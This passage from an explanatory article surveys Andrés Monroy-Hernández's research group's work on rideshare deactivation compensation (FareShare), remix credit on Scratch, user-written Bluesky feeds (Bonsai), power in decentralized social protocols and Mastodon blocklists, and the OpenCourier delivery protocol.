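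A separate Colorado law that took effect in August 2026 also changes deactivation rules by requiring a person, not an algorithm, to review complaints about drivers, according to KUNC's *New Colorado rideshare safety provisions go into effect this month* (2026).

### FareShare and the cost of a lost account

Drivers in Washington state already had a right to compensation for wrongful deactivation, but proving the amount was slow. Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025), including Monroy-Hernández, worked with the state's largest rideshare union to build *FareShare*, a tool for proving how much drivers are owed. It collects drivers' records through FairFare's sign-up process.

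The formula comes from rules written for Seattle. It divides the driver's earnings in the 12 weeks before deactivation by 84 days, then multiplies the result by the number of days without access. A driver who earned $12,600 in those weeks averaged $150 a day, so 40 days without access come to $6,000, plus interest. If the company won't supply or accept earnings records, the rate is $200 a day instead.

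Without FareShare, 80% of drivers who qualified for the union's representation got their deactivations overturned between July 2021 and December 2023. The union had also recovered about $3.5 million for drivers. But staff had to photograph weeks of earnings on each driver's phone, type them into a spreadsheet, and calculate the interest. If a week was missing, the driver had to come back. Some drivers couldn't open their accounts.

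With FareShare, a union representative helps the driver link an account, and the records usually arrive within a day. A lawyer then enters the deactivation date and downloads a report. In the three months from December 31, 2024, 122 users linked 178 accounts, as one person can link both Uber and Lyft. Records arrived for 143 of the accounts but not for the other 35, which were mostly Uber accounts.

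The researchers estimate that the tool "could reduce" the time needed by over 95%. Collecting records would take about 2.5 minutes instead of 25, and preparing the report would take about two minutes instead of two or three hours. The final version, *FareShare* (2026), keeps the word "could", which matters because representatives went on taking screenshots. They did so because the lawyers wanted a second source of evidence and didn't yet fully trust the tool. "We still collect data the same way," one said. The tool seems to save the lawyers time when the data arrives, but the saving at intake was mostly hypothetical.

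The records were useful in ways the researchers hadn't planned. In one case, a company had left out a disputed trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the union's lawyers used the location data to show that the trip happened. They also used a driver's Uber earnings to open negotiations with Lyft.

Trust was harder to build. During sign-up, Uber sometimes emailed drivers to warn of a login from Chicago when they were in Seattle. This is frightening for someone who has already lost an account, and union staff had to reassure drivers. The consent form, written to satisfy a university ethics board, also intimidated people, especially those who didn't read English well. Representatives often completed the process on the driver's phone.

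Drivers also had to click a separate button to share their data with the union. Some missed it, so the lawyers had no data to use. Organizers wanted sharing to be the default, with a representative explaining the terms. That would be easier, but a driver who has just lost their income is in a poor position to refuse the people offering to get it back, and a default makes refusing even harder. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues suggest letting the union run the tool under its own consent rules and requiring a separate agreement for research. That seems better, because drivers shouldn't have to join a study to get legal help.

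The union would also need someone to maintain the tool. When accounts failed to sync, the lawyers couldn't tell why, and they sometimes gave up on using it for a case. One said they would need "an IT guy who does this".

According to Princeton University, Monroy-Hernández hopes companies will eventually share pay data voluntarily, so that drivers no longer need FairFare. His group's own policy memo gives good reasons to doubt that they will. A legal requirement is more promising. Colorado already requires companies to keep each trip's payment record available to the driver for at least a year. A similar rule in Washington would give the union's lawyers most of what they need to calculate lost wages, without asking frightened drivers to log in through a company they have never heard of.

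## Communities that run their own systems

Much of Monroy-Hernández's research starts from the idea that people affected by a system should have a say in its rules and sometimes own it. How much say they get varies between projects. Designers can consult people and then decide for themselves, as the administrators of the children's programming site Scratch did when users complained about copying. They can give each person control over their own settings, as Bonsai does for social media feeds. Or a community can run the system and set its rules, as happens on thousands of Mastodon servers and as his group wants for its OpenCourier delivery network. The drivers' union that helped choose what FairFare would measure had more influence than the Scratch users, but the researchers still ran the tool.

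Sohyeon Hwang, a postdoctoral researcher who works with Monroy-Hernández, says in Siegel Family Endowment's *Sohyeon Hwang on the Challenge and Promise of Coordinating Governance*, "Andrés and I are both interested in community-owned technologies." His own 2022 remark about people building technology for their own benefit did not go as far as ownership.

### Credit on Scratch

Scratch lets children publish games and animations and "remix" one another's work by downloading and changing it. By 2010, 28% of its projects were remixes. Some children were upset when others remixed their work. A 13-year-old complained that another user had changed the background of his game and called the game hers. A 16-year-old suggested that the software add the name of everyone who had worked on a project. The administrators came to think that missing credit caused much of the anger, so six weeks after the site's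 2007 launch they made the site show the original project and its author under every remix.

Users welcomed the feature, but it doesn't seem to have made them happier about remixes. In *Computers Can't Give Credit* (2015, first presented at CHI in 2011), Monroy-Hernández, Hill and colleagues examined 932 remixes that the original creator had seen. Two people sorted the creators' comments into positive, neutral and negative, and the researchers counted the absence of a comment as silence. Reactions before and after the change did not differ significantly (p = 0.27).

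The researchers then looked at whether the remixer had written a credit in the project's notes, which about 30% had done. With a written credit, 31% of creators reacted positively, compared with 16% without one. Negative reactions barely differed, at 14% with a credit and 16% without. The main difference was that creators who might have stayed silent reacted positively instead.

Interviews with 12 young people help explain why. Jon, aged nine, dismissed the automatic line because "it always says that." Others liked that a person could add a thank-you. Two thought administrators could settle disputes by writing the credit into the remixer's notes, which would make it look as if the remixer had given it.

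The comparison of written credits can't establish cause, since children who thank people may also make more original or respectful remixes. The researchers call their results tentative. But the study is a good warning about consultation, because users had proposed and praised the feature and the complaints still continued. Scratch later began urging children to write the credit themselves.

### Choosing what a feed shows

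Most social media companies rank posts by predicting what a user will click on, watch or answer. El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, with Monroy-Hernández among them, built a system that works from a written request instead. It runs on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds, and has four stages:

1. The user describes the feed they want. A language model, GPT-4o, suggests accounts, searches and other sources, along with rules about what to include or limit. The user can edit all of these.
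2. The software collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days, and then checks for new ones every 30 minutes.
3. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's rules. A zero removes the post.
4. The software ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings using weights the user has chosen.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in summer 2025. They built 36 feeds, of which 20 covered several topics and the rest covered a single interest, such as college basketball. For 15 feeds, people asked to exclude something. One wanted their usual timeline "without any US mention", and others wanted less politics or outrage. Some users enjoyed being able to like a post without worrying that similar ones would take over their feed.

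Four participants kept refining their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. Five made few changes and then left their feeds as they were. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either stopped using it or built a different one. One participant wanted more control but admitted, "I also want to continue to be lazy."

The objection that participation takes time is therefore partly justified, even for volunteers who were interested enough to join the study. El Malki and colleagues suggest a hybrid, in which the system learns from behavior and the user corrects it when necessary. That would save effort but bring back some of the guessing that participants had been glad to escape. *Social.Wiki* (2026), which describes a website whose users can rewrite both its software and its rules, notes that many people never change defaults. Whoever writes the defaults therefore has a good deal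 of power, even if users can change many settings.

Seven people rated posts from 14 of the feeds and judged 70% relevant and 23% either irrelevant or something the user had asked to exclude. When one participant asked for posts from people nearby, Bonsai had no location data but produced suggestions anyway, without warning that it couldn't meet the request. Participants also struggled to tell which source a post had come from, so it was hard to know what to fix.

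The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that people are better off with Bonsai than with an ordinary feed, but it does show that they can describe what they want in some detail. A few participants worried that they would use this ability to build echo chambers. El Malki and colleagues also worry about "user agency theatre", in which companies offer controls that few people use and keep everyone else on a feed designed to hold their attention.

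### Power without a central company

Bonsai was possible because Bluesky uses an open protocol, a public set of rules for how programs exchange data. Anyone can write software that follows the rules, so in principle no single company has to control the network. *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (Oshinowo, Hwang et al., 2025), another paper Monroy-Hernández co-wrote, compares four of these protocols and draws on interviews with ten people who had created, used or studied them. In all four, power tended to become concentrated again.

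| Protocol | Well-known service | Who controls a user's account | Where power collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityPub | Mastodon | Usually the server's administrator | Administrators and the largest servers |
| AT Protocol | Bluesky | Usually the server's operator, though users can move | The company behind the main app and shared infrastructure |
| Nostr | Damus | The user, who holds an irreplaceable key | The most visible apps and servers |
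| Farcaster | Warpcast | The user, through a cryptocurrency wallet | Teams that can afford to run the main app and servers |

This happens largely because independence is expensive or inconvenient. To run a fully separate version of Bluesky, a group would need its own app, server and relay, which gathers posts from across the network and takes a lot of computing power. A Bluesky engineer told the researchers, "If we went shitty (we'd hope) someone else could start another one." Nostr users don't depend on any operator for their accounts, but nobody can restore an account if its user loses the key.

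Bluesky had more than 25 million users by late 2024. One developer attributed its popularity to its familiar accounts, which don't require people to manage keys. This design also left operators in charge of users' accounts.

Each Mastodon server has its own administrator and rules. Moderators on one server can't remove posts from another, but they can block the other server entirely. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025), Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, including Monroy-Hernández, examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users. Only 364, or 20%, published a list of the servers they blocked, though some of the others may have had nothing to publish. Of the servers that published lists, 169 gave reasons, most commonly spam and harassment.

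Blocking another server can protect a community from abuse it has no other way to stop, but it also cuts off everyone on that server, including people who did nothing wrong. The 12 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed, nearly all of them moderators, disagreed about how much this matters. One said a mistaken block is "not the end of the world", since people can complain and the moderator can reverse it. Another feared that blocklists would repeat what happens on larger platforms, where organized groups report queer users until a moderation system bans them.

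Moderators are often short of time, so some use shared lists of servers to block. One of these, CARIAD, relies heavily on the decisions of major Mastodon providers and includes servers that at least 51% of its sources block. Its maintainers acknowledge that it favors the perspectives of richer countries and lacks protection for marginalized communities. Another list, Seirdy Tier-0, normally includes a server only if 15 of its 27 unnamed sources block it. Each server's moderators can ignore these lists, but the people who compile them can still influence who talks to whom across much of the network.

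Local control can therefore exclude people unfairly, and so can a central company. On Mastodon, a user can often move to another server, but then someone who did nothing wrong has to do the work of moving. Records of who made each block, when and why would help, and moderators wanted them. One moderator suggested a scorecard for each server's blocklist. A session listed in FediForum's *Governing Together* (2026) previewed a similar idea, "nutritional labels" for community governance.

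*Governing Together* (Hwang, Rollins and colleagues, 2026), the paper discussed at that session, goes further. Drawing on workshops with 24 people, Monroy-Hernández and his co-authors propose tools that help communities coordinate on shared problems while still governing themselves. This seems a better answer to bad blocks than leaving each server on its own, though it gives volunteers more to do.

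### OpenCourier

Monroy-Hernández's group wants to apply the same approach to delivery. A small delivery service usually rents software from a vendor and has to persuade customers to install another app. In *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work*, Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) describe OpenCourier, an open protocol that would let independent services exchange information. A service could be a local company, a workers' cooperative or one person with a bicycle.

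The protocol standardizes three kinds of connection:

- **Between services and directories.** A directory lists each service's name, area, rules and terms, so that couriers and restaurants can find it. A union or a city could run one, and no service has to join.
- **Between services and couriers' apps.** Couriers can accept or reject jobs, report their progress, and set preferences such as working hours, neighborhoods and maximum weight. They can also leave notes for one another about things like parking.
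- **Between services and outsiders.** A restaurant sends a quote with the pickup and drop-off points, the deadline and the proposed pay. The service can accept it, refuse it or make a counteroffer. Services can also export their records for researchers and regulators.

Suppose a restaurant offers $7 for a three-mile delivery and sends the quote to several local services. One refuses, and another asks for $9. If the restaurant agrees, the second service's software offers the job to a courier, who can still turn it down. The restaurant chooses a service and negotiates the price, and couriers choose which services to work for, whereas a conventional platform would set the terms for both. Couriers can use one app for several services.

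The service still keeps a lot of power. OpenCourier records couriers' preferences but lets each service decide what to do with them. It doesn't set minimum pay or give couriers a vote. A service that deactivates a courier must fill in a "reason" field, but an operator could just type "policy violation". Liu and colleagues write that open protocols guarantee data transparency, but in their example services choose whether to share data. Colorado's disclosure law is stronger in this respect, because companies can't opt out.

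Their main safeguard is competition. Couriers can leave a service that treats them badly, so operators have a reason to treat them well. That works only where another service has enough orders to offer them.

The group has built a demonstration directory, a courier app for iPhone and Android, and server software that a non-expert can manage. The server can assign a job to the nearest courier, the most senior courier, or one the operator picks. None of these methods uses the preferences couriers enter. Liu and colleagues presented OpenCourier as a vision rather than a finished system, and had not yet tested it with working couriers.

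### The trouble with being small

The group had already studied the businesses that might adopt such a system. In *Mapping the Landscape of Independent Food Delivery Platforms in the United States*, Liu, Liaqat and colleagues (2024) found 495 delivery services besides Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub, with at least one in every state except Vermont. They also surveyed 29 of these services, partly through a trade association.

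Small services can survive. Among the surveyed services that had received any orders the week before, about half had handled no more than 200. Of the 22 services that answered a question about their finances, 14 had made a profit in the previous quarter. But 128 of the 495 services were no longer active, though some of these had merged with competitors or sold to larger ones rather than failed.

Software is the problem OpenCourier is best placed to solve. Twenty of 27 owners were dissatisfied with their software, but one had heard that a custom system would cost $180,000 to $200,000. Vendors charge $0.25 to $0.99 per order, and some add monthly fees. At 200 orders a week, the per-order charges add up to roughly $2,600 to $10,300 a year. Free software could save a service much of that, though someone would still have to host and maintain it.

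The shortage of couriers is harder to fix. It was the most common complaint, raised by 17 of the 24 services that answered the question. The researchers suggested that a service without enough couriers could forward orders to one with spare couriers, but no service in the survey reported having too many. Forwarding might still help if neighboring services are busy at different hours.

Ten of the 24 also complained of too few orders. OpenCourier gives restaurants a way to find couriers, but its designers haven't yet worked out how to connect it to the apps where customers order food. Other community-run systems also have trouble attracting people. Social.Wiki has about a hundred users, and *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) concludes that decentralized social technologies have not yet reached mainstream adoption.

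Local ownership also doesn't guarantee couriers a say. The survey counted any service outside the big three as independent, and some of these services charged restaurants commissions as high as 40%. Many owners took pride in answering the phone themselves and giving money to local charities. A courier may well prefer working for such an owner, but the owner still makes the rules. Couriers would need a cooperative or voting rights within the service to make the rules themselves, and OpenCourier leaves both optional.
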